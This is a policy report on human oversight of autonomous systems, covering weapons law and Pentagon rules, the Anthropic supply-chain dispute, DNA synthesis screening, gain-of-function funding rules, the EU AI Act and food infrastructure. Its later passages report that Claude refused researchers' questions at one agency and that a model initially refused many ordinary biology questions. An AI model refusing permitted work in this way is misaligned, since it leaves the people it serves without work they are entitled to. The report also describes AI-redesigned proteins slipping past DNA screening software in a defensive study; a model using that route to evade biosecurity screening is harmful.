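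Safeguards also take time and money to maintain. Sensors drift, batteries run down, and someone has to test the alarm. The rover's safety functions took up two processor cores and complicated the design and testing. But Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof when they replace the complex controller. That could save a lot of work for a company that installs a new AI model every few months.

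### What a fixed limit can't judge

An interlock can keep a temperature below 60°C or a drone inside a square on the map because sensors can measure temperature and position, but no sensor can measure whether a target is lawful. A school bus may drive into the permitted area while the drone is armed, or soldiers there may surrender. Software can try to recognise these situations, but then safety again depends on the software's interpretation. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for checking AI agents' changes to cloud computing systems, similarly distinguishes between enforcing a procedure for approving an action, which a gate can do strictly, and checking whether the action makes sense, where the result is only probably right.

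A limit also depends on what the instruments can detect. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated chemistry laboratory that made an unexpected by-product with the same mass as the intended compound. The standard instrument identified molecules by their mass, so it could not tell the two apart, and the system went on to the next steps. The laboratory solved the problem by adding a second method of analysis based on a different principle.

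More instruments would not stop a dangerous experiment that runs exactly as planned. An agent could keep every volume, temperature and robot movement within its limits while running a series of experiments that made a virus more infectious. Bans and screening DNA orders cover only dangers that someone has foreseen, so a scientist still needs to decide whether the laboratory should run an unfamiliar experiment.

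## Rules on human control of weapons

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. Under this law, the judgement of whether a target is lawful is left to people, because no sensor can measure it. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel never joined the treaty, but both accept that customary law, which binds every state, contains similar rules.

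The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions by doing everything feasible to check the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

These duties fall on the people who plan and carry out an attack. They may not know exactly what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Suppose a commander sends a drone at 6 a.m. to circle a fuel depot for three hours and attack any military tanker lorry it finds. The depot is deserted at dawn, but a school bus stops beside it at 8. At launch, the commander was right to expect little civilian harm, but that judgement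 is out of date two hours later, and the drone may not be able to revise it. Limits on how long and where a weapon may search help keep the commander's judgement valid.

### Who answers for a machine's error

If an autonomous drone sent to hit a lorry hit a civilian bus instead, a court might find nobody to convict. For most war crimes, it can convict only someone who meant to harm civilians or knew that it would happen. The commander meant to hit the lorry, and the programmer may have finished work years earlier. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to stop their subordinates' crimes, but a drone can't commit a crime. Critics say this leaves an "accountability gap", because there is no person to punish. The state would still be responsible for what its forces did and could owe compensation.

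Accountability can also be missing when a human makes the decision. US Central Command disciplined nobody after a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003, although an officer had given the order that led to the launch. Lawmakers could narrow this gap by holding commanders responsible for launching a weapon without knowing enough about what it will do.

In June 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. According to Small Wars Journal's summary (2026), it makes commanders at every level personally accountable for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance. That accountability doesn't clearly extend to mistaken attacks.

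### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). As an internal order, it binds the Pentagon and the armed forces, and the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. This covers both weapons that an operator can override (human on the loop) and weapons that an operator can't (human out of the loop). The 2012 version referred to a "human operator", according to the Federation of American Scientists. The 2023 version dropped the word "human", but this changed little because it defines an operator as a person.

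The directive requires designers to give commanders and operators the means to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It doesn't explain what is appropriate or require a person to approve each attack. An essay in the American magazine Providence criticises Pentagon officials for assuring audiences that policy always keeps a human in the loop, because policy has never done so outside nuclear weapons. The essay also argues that the phrase is ambiguous, since whether a human is in the loop depends on which decisions the loop includes. For example, a pilot who fires an AMRAAM air-to-air missile chooses the target, but the missile then finds it with its own radar and works out its own path.

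Other requirements are easier to check. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions they have to take and which the system will take by itself. The Patriot launcher setting that meant "prepare" in one mode and "fire" in another would probably not meet this requirement.

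Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Before approving a weapon for use, the officials must verify that it has passed a legal review and realistic tests, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

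The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this senior review. The examples below apply its rules to typical cases.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that searches an area and attacks targets it selects | Yes | It is autonomous and no exemption applies |
| A supervised gun that fires at people approaching a base | Yes | The exemptions for defence cover only attacks on equipment |
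| A missile that homes in on a target an operator selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| A supervised battery that defends a base against a missile barrage | No | It defends a site with people in it from urgent attacks |
| A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from drones | No | It defends a military vehicle or vessel |
| A device that automatically jams enemy drones | No | It uses non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment |

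Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit the fourth row, so a system with well-documented fatal errors would not need senior review. The exemption makes sense for weapons that have only seconds to respond, but it depends on the system being able to tell a missile from an aircraft. Exempt weapons still need testing, a legal review and trained operators. The deputy defence secretary can waive senior review for other weapons if there is an urgent military need.

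The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the armed forces intend to use them. Just Security notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Commanders need approval to use such a weapon autonomously, but its hardware does not necessarily prevent them from doing so without it.

Outsiders can't tell how well the review works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by congressional researchers that no weapon was known to have gone through it. Pentagon officials declined to discuss individual weapons with DefenseScoop (2023). It may be that no weapon needed a review, or that the reviews are secret.

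### Whether the American rules have changed

The directive did not change in 2025. According to CSIS, NSPM-11, dated 5 June 2026, ordered the defence secretary to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego confirmed the order in a letter to the defence secretary (Gallego, 2026) and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new version shortened testing, sped up deployment or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgement. No new version is publicly known as of late November, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

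Congress may write some of the rules into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the 2027 defence bill that a Senate committee completed in June. The draft, which has no force unless it becomes law, would require weapons to let operators supervise them, stop them and take manual control, and to record the data and logic they used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses, which would fill a serious gap in the evidence. But the same draft urges the department to maximise its use of these technologies, and the Pentagon has proposed a two-thirds cut to the budget of the office that would check their testing.

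It is unclear how closely the Pentagon follows its current guidance. In October, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage, and the principles are guidance that officials are expected to follow, so these answers don't prove that anyone broke a rule. The office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts.

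### The talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Since 2014, governments have discussed adding autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

Before the November 2026 conference, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Mother Jones.

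The UN talks on autonomous weapons ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, after negotiators spent hours arguing over a few words. The Greek outlet InfoCom reports that some formal sessions had earlier been lost to Russian objections about procedure. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, and a binding protocol is one option.

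Governments have agreed to produce a text for the first time in more than a decade of discussion, but they have not agreed to be bound by it. The states that objected this year can object again in 2028. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

Critics say the objectors want to develop these weapons without restrictions. In earlier rounds, the objectors argued that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, that there is no agreed definition of them, and that a ban could block technology that makes attacks more accurate. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments, such as the political declaration on military AI it launched in 2023.

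The first argument is correct but incomplete, because existing law doesn't specify how many hours a drone may search or how large an area it may cover. The difficulty over definitions is serious, because a careless ban could outlaw the automatic defences that protect ships and bases. A treaty could exempt these defences, as the American directive exempts them from senior review. The claim about accuracy still lacks independent evidence from the battlefield.

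Some observers and former military officials quoted by InfoCom want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines negotiated the 1997 treaty that way, after the convention had produced only restrictions. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind its members quickly and put pressure on other states, but those that make the most advanced systems might not join.

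### What the Red Cross proposes

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't adequately predict. It wants restrictions on all others. In its 2021 position, it suggested allowing them to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. It also proposed limiting how long, where and on what scale they operate, keeping them away from civilians, and making sure that a person can supervise them and switch them off in time.

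The first ban follows from existing law, because a commander who can't predict a weapon's effects can't judge whether an attack is proportionate. The second ban has both ethical and practical grounds. A tank usually remains a lawful target, but a soldier stops being one after surrendering or being badly wounded, and software may not recognise when that has happened.

Of the cases described earlier, the ban on targeting people would clearly cover the Kargu-2 if it attacked soldiers as the UN panel suggested. It would not cover either Patriot shootdown, because the battery misidentified the aircraft as a missile. It might not cover the targeting software in Gaza either, since a person approved the targets and the software did not fire any weapons. The proposal would need separate rules for such software to cover the most serious recent allegations.

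### Commitments on nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political, and it neither defined control nor provided for inspections. It still matters because the two governments agree on little else about military AI.

The United States made a broader commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted by Providence, to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover the warnings and analysis that reach the president before a decision. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year.

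Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but these promises allow a lot of automation. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system for ordering a retaliatory launch if an attack has killed the country's leaders. Former Soviet officers have said that a small crew in a bunker would make the final decision, which would technically keep a human in control.

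The Senate committee's draft would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, an idea that members of both parties proposed in 2023. It would not ban AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, as a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. A ban on automated launch decisions also does not restrict warning systems. The Soviet computer that Petrov distrusted in 1983 could not launch weapons, but it was dangerous because its false warning might have persuaded people who could.

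### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to set limits by contract. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in military operations in 2024, and in January 2026 it asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes without restriction. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's spokesman said in February that the Pentagon didn't want to use AI for either, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore largely about whether the government or the company should set the limits.

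On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let him exclude it from defence contracts. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and called the government's evidence "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she found that the designation did not meet the law's requirements and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system.

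The other law, known as FASCSA, refers to "any person". On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains the majority's reasoning. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that lives would be lost if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. They did not require proof of malice, but the dissenting judge would have.

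The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* supports the government. It argues that officials who answer to the public should decide how to fight wars, and that a supplier who can withhold technology creates a risk even without meaning to. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Both concerns are reasonable. A commander needs to know in advance what a tool will refuse to do, but the government could meet that need by buying from someone else, without barring its contractors from using Anthropic's products in their defence work.

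Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not announced a decision by 20 November. For now, the FASCSA designation is in force and a permanent injunction blocks the other designation.

Neither court decided whether fully autonomous weapons are lawful or whether Claude is reliable enough to control one. Even if Anthropic wins, its limits will bind only customers who accept its terms, and the company could change those limits. NSPM-11 also limits suppliers' control by directing agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval.

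### What would count as meaningful control

Campaigners introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and governments have never agreed on what it means. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people using it, such as the presence of civilians. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

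This suggests four practical questions about a single attack. Did the person know what kinds of object the weapon would attack? Did they have information about the target that didn't come from the weapon? Did they have time to use that information? Could they still stop the attack if circumstances changed? The crew over Kosovo who steered their missile into a field could answer yes to all four. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had an approval button but little independent information about the target.

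A commander can also exercise control before launch. If an army fires an anti-ship missile with a ten-minute limit into a stretch of sea where recent surveillance shows only warships, a person may not need to approve the final choice of ship. The same missile would need much closer supervision in a busy shipping lane. A rule that only required someone to press a button for each attack would treat both cases the same way.

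### How an inspector could verify it

Inspectors can count missile silos, but a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may look identical. A software update could turn one into the other after the inspectors leave.

Some physical signs and staffing levels help show whether people can supervise a weapon. If a drone has no radio receiver, nobody can supervise it after launch. If ten operators supervise 500 attacks in ten minutes, each has an average of 12 seconds per attack, however good their screens are.

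Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two arms-control researchers, suggested in 2013 that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw, what they approved and when. The army would give inspectors only a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the record. If an attack later came under suspicion, the army would hand over the full record and the inspectors would check that it matched the code. This would make records hard to falsify after an attack without requiring armies to reveal all their military secrets in advance.

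Checking attack records can't reveal attacks that an army never recorded, and an army could fake a record from the start. The records can show that someone pressed a button, but not that they understood the decision. Inspectors would also need to interview operators and watch exercises.

States sometimes accept treaties they can't verify. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspections, and states have largely kept to it. The Biological Weapons Convention has none either, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be closer to the second case, because armies expect these weapons to be very useful and could easily hide the software.

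### Whether approving a machine's list is enough

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover software that produces a list of targets for weapons to strike. The people who use the list still have to obey the law of war. CSIS recommends treating the whole chain, from sensors to strike, as a weapon system.

Approval of such a list amounts to meaningful control only if the reviewer makes a real decision about each name. A reviewer can do this by examining the original intelligence on each target, with time to look for contrary evidence and the freedom to reject a name without penalty, but not by approving a name after the 20-second check that an Israeli officer described to +972.

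An inspector could use records of rejections as a rough test of human review. Suppose an army knows from earlier checks that 10% of the names its software produces are wrong. If a team reviews 1,000 names, about 100 are likely to be wrong. If the team rejects only 20, it has caught at most about a fifth of the errors. A high rejection rate wouldn't prove that the review was good, because the team might be rejecting correct names.

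An exercise can test this more directly. The inspector could give a reviewer a list that mixes 30 names known to be wrong with correct ones. If the reviewer caught all 30, the inspector could be 95% confident that they would catch at least about 90% of similar errors under the same conditions. The pace and the proportion of wrong names would have to match real operations. The test itself must be run only in exercises, because in a real operation a missed name could lead to an attack on an innocent person.

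## Rules on laboratories, food and other infrastructure

Laboratories send orders for synthetic DNA as strings of letters to companies that make the molecules and ship them. Nearly every order is fine, but the company has to find the few that aren't, much like an officer reviewing a list of targets. Governments concentrate on synthesis because a genetic design, whether written by a scientist or an AI model, can't infect anyone until somebody makes it.

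### How a supplier screens a DNA order

Screening usually has three stages:

1. The supplier checks who the customer is, whether their institution exists and whether they have a plausible reason to want the DNA.
2. Software compares the order with known sequences and flags any close match to a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous microbe or toxin.
3. A biologist examines each flagged order. Many matches are harmless, because dangerous microbes share ordinary genes with harmless relatives. If doubts remain, the supplier questions the customer and then ships the order, refuses it or reports it.

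The US health department recommended such checks in voluntary guidance (HHS, 2023). It wanted screening to expand beyond regulated organisms and toxins to every sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity. That is harder than looking for a resemblance, because the software has to recognise what a sequence does. A 2024 US framework set 13 October 2026 as the date for this change, but the promised guidance on how to do it had not appeared by early October, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

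Screening software also needs regular updates. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a 2025 study in which some proteins redesigned by AI got past the software in computer tests. The researchers didn't show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the study appeared.

Like all human review, the third stage depends on people staying alert while they check mostly harmless cases. Suppose a supplier receives 50,000 orders a month, the software flags 1% of them, and a biologist needs half an hour to review each flagged order. Review then takes 250 hours a month. If one order in a million comes from somebody who intends harm, the supplier receives one every 20 months on average, and its biologists clear about 10,000 harmless orders in that time.

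### The American rules of November 2026

On 5 November, the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a policy called NSTM-6. NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the policy's main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The same applies to benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory.

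To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, using a system verified by the standards institute NIST. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers initially checked stretches of 200 nucleotides (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). Qualifying suppliers must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Like an interlock, this safeguard doesn't depend on anyone in the laboratory paying attention.

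Suppliers used to vouch for themselves, but NIST will test them and their screening systems by posing as an attacker. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*. But he doubted that NIST would get enough money for so much work in so little time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University supported screening but considered it only one tool among many. She wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether an outbreak was natural or deliberate.

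The policy's main limit is that it doesn't bind buyers who use only private money. A supplier with both kinds of customer may screen everyone, but one that serves only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Suppliers that screen then have to compete with suppliers that skip the expense, the kind of pressure described earlier for armies and shops.

A law could remove that disadvantage. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill, introduced in January 2026, that would direct the commerce secretary to make suppliers screen orders and customers. Large American DNA companies and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed legislation for the whole market. California has considered a similar requirement, but The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that a patchwork of state rules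 would be hard to run and easy to avoid.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules may also lead foreign companies to adopt screening, even without a treaty, because they want to keep access to the American market. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, aim for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

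### Research the US government won't fund

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, covers laboratory research and is separate from the screening of DNA orders. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, for example by helping it to spread or resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society.

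Earlier policies relied mainly on lists of microbes and types of experiment. The new federal policy applies to any biological agent and sorts research by its likely outcome. Federal agencies can't fund a project that seeks a dangerous outcome or has a substantial risk of producing one. If a project only has the potential to produce one, they may fund it after an outside review. "Potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* points out that institutions will need a defensible way to tell the two categories apart.

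The policy sets out the following procedure:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the project falls into either category and confirms the decision in writing.
2. If it might, a panel of at least five experts at the institution helps the researcher weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to prevent dangerous results.
3. A single national review body examines the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
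4. The funding agency decides whether to pay for the work.

The first step relies on the judgement of a person who wants the project to go ahead. To check this judgement, the national body may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project is not dangerous. If it audits a random quarter each year, an institution that wrongly makes four such statements has a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of having at least one audited. The penalties are similar to those for breaking the DNA rules, so even a modest chance of an audit could make institutions careful.

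### Experiments chosen by AI

The funding ban depends on what an experiment does to a biological agent, so it applies whether a scientist or an AI model chose the experiment. The policy explicitly covers laboratory work that results from computer-based research. It doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person "of concern" takes part. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will set up a group to monitor AI in biology but does not ban AI from hazardous projects.

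No provision deals with a system that chooses its next experiment by itself. The procedure depends on a researcher being able to describe the work in advance, but a self-driving laboratory chooses later experiments based on earlier results. Researchers must tell the funding agency when a project's aims change, but the software in a vaccine project could move on to riskier experiments while the aim stayed the same.

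The lead researcher also has to keep evaluating the work. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop it at once and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. The 24 hours start when somebody recognises the problem. A laboratory that runs experiments without approval for each one, as in the Ginkgo trial, could finish a dangerous experiment before anyone noticed.

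Institutions can lose funding if they fail to recognise unexpected dangerous research, so they have a reason to set limits before the robots start work. Funding agencies could also require every risk plan to list the kinds of experiment that software may choose without a scientist's approval.

Privately funded laboratories face fewer rules. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow it, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping all such research would take a new law. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found no overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls the possession, use and transfer of certain dangerous microbes and toxins, including in private laboratories.

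### Customers of cloud laboratories

A cloud laboratory can see more of a customer's plans than a DNA supplier, because it receives instructions for the experiment as well as a list of materials. RAND has surveyed 15 organisations in this field, and there are proposals for them to adopt common customer checks. With common checks, a customer whom one laboratory rejected for good reason couldn't simply go to a less careful one. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) called for investment in monitoring cloud laboratories, DNA suppliers and benchtop machines.

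Laboratories could all make the same check of the customer's identity, their institution and its approval for the type of work. If an AI agent places the order, the laboratory would also need the name of a person responsible for it. Sharing information about refused customers would be harder, because laboratories compete and promise confidentiality, and because a wrongly refused scientist would need a way to appeal.

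Britain is funding research on these risks through its new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. It aims to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Neither aim involves licensing laboratories or approving experiments. The companies' money gives the lab resources that a public body would struggle to find, but up to two-thirds of its funding would come from developers whose models may contribute to the risk.

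### Human oversight in EU law

The European Union's AI Act is a binding law with a general requirement for human oversight. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
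- interpret the system's output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system in a safe state

Organisations that use such a system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

A human on the loop can be enough to satisfy Article 14, which doesn't generally require a human in the loop. The amount of oversight depends on the risk and on how autonomous the system is. But for most uses of remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

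Ben Green's objection that people often can't provide the oversight such rules demand applies here too. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since teaching students about it only partly helped in Skitka's experiment. To know whether oversight works, a regulator would have to see supervisors catch errors, because a training certificate doesn't prove that they can.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Its entry on critical infrastructure covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Food isn't on that list, although other EU legislation treats it as a critical sector. Software that orders a supermarket's milk or sets the temperature of its freezers is therefore not high-risk under this entry. An AI safety component in a power station, which supplies the electricity that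 freezers need, might be.

The Act also leaves out much of the AI used in weapons and biological research. It doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes, or to systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The research exemption doesn't cover a general-purpose model such as GPT-5, because its developer sells it for many other uses, but it would probably cover a model that a university built only to choose its own experiments.

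Even for power and water, the duties are not yet in force. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. The delay gives developers time to prepare, but for at least another year companies can install such systems before the duties apply. Once they do apply, developers of infrastructure systems will generally assess their own compliance, with no outside inspection first.

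### Advice on AI in operational technology

The most relevant guidance for factories, pumps and freezers is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which American and Australian cybersecurity agencies published in December 2025 with partners in five other countries. It advises operators to learn how AI can fail, ask whether they need it for a particular task, decide who is responsible for it, and build in human oversight and systems that fail safely.

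The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions in these settings. They also prefer that equipment send data to an AI system without giving the system a permanent connection back. A supermarket could follow this advice by letting an AI model read its freezer temperatures and suggest savings, while a technician changes the settings. The supermarket would lose some of the savings from automatic adjustment, but an attacker who took over the model couldn't use it to thaw the food.

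The advice fits the engineering evidence, but it is voluntary. The French freezer attacks succeeded against controllers that shops had left open to the internet, even though security agencies had advised against this for years. Shops that ignore basic advice about passwords and connections are unlikely to follow more demanding advice about AI.

### Who oversees the American food supply

Food-safety law makes companies responsible for selling safe food, whether a person or software controls the food's temperature. It deals mainly with whether food is fit to eat and hardly covers how much stock a company keeps or whether its staff can work without software. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must also help protect the food sector from cyberattacks.

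On 19 November 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on how well the Department of Agriculture and the FDA do this work. According to MeriTalk, the auditors examined 16 requirements under a 2021 defence law. Both agencies met most of them, but Agriculture fell short on two and the FDA on three. Neither gave the cybersecurity agency CISA continuous information about threats. Neither ran a cyber exercise for the sector, though Agriculture had given the sites it regulates materials for practising their response to a ransomware attack. The FDA also had no coordinated plans for responding to an emergency.

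Both agencies blamed a lack of staff and money. The responsible office at the Agriculture Department had nobody working on this full time, and food companies had no dedicated way to report a cyber incident to the FDA. GAO urged both agencies to improve exercises and the sharing of threat information, and to work out whether they needed more resources. Without a sector-wide exercise, nobody knows whether warehouses, shops and agencies could together keep food moving during a long outage, because a drill at one company doesn't test how they coordinate.

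The Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that 73 of the department's 82 AI uses lacked the required security authorisation, MeriTalk reports. Two of the other nine lacked required documents, leaving seven in order. The department had also missed an April 2026 deadline for basic risk controls on its most important AI systems. The systems without authorisation may be safe, but nobody has completed the check that would show whether they are.

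The list of 82 AI uses may be incomplete, because the department relied on its offices to report what they used. Officials agreed to keep a continuous inventory and require risk assessments, and aimed to finish the reforms by the end of 2026. The audit covered the department's own uses of AI, so it doesn't show how well food companies control theirs, though it suggests that the department isn't ready to inspect them.

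### Who approves, who inspects and what is binding

The table compares the main rules for each field. The first three rows and the last concern the United States.

| | Who must approve | Who checks | What is binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| New autonomous weapons | Three senior Pentagon officials, unless the weapon is exempt | The Pentagon itself | The law of war and an internal directive |
| Synthetic DNA | A certified supplier, before shipping | NIST tests suppliers and screening systems | A condition of federal funding, in full force from October 2027 |
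| High-risk biological research | The funding agency, after outside review | The institution, the agency and the national review body | A condition of federal funding; separate law for listed microbes and toxins |
| AI safety components in EU power and water | No outside approval in most cases | The developer first, then national authorities | The AI Act, from December 2027 |
| Food ordering and refrigeration | The company | Food inspectors, who mainly check the food and its handling | Food-safety law; the AI guidance is voluntary |

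Of the three areas, weapons require approval from the most senior officials but receive the least outside inspection. Biological research has the most detailed procedures, but whether many of them apply depends on who funds the work. A food company can let an AI agent do its ordering without asking any regulator. This is reasonable if the agent orders lettuce for one shop, but harder to defend if it supplies a whole region with infant formula.

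None of these rules sets a maximum time for noticing that an automated system has gone wrong. The research policy comes closest, but its 24-hour limit applies only to reporting.

### Whether rules slow useful work

Every check delays some legitimate work. A 90-day review is short for a five-year project but long during an outbreak, when a vaccine team may need an answer within days. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who supports DNA screening, expects the new rules to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers. A food shipment may spoil while it waits for a signature, and extra staff and paperwork would burden a small company more than a large chain.

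Restrictions on information also have drawbacks. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* describes a RAND report with nine measures against biological attacks that use AI, including protection for some biological data and software. Much of the same data also helps researchers find new medicines, and open access to it has served science well.

RAND's lead author, Steph Guerra, proposes tiered access, in which most data would stay open and only scientists who had shown that their work was legitimate could use the data most vulnerable to misuse. Anthropic has done something similar with its models. Claude Fable 5 initially refused many ordinary biology questions. An update in August cut these mistaken refusals by about 85%, and in September the company began giving vetted life scientists wider access. The 85% figure does not measure whether the update also let more harmful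 requests through.

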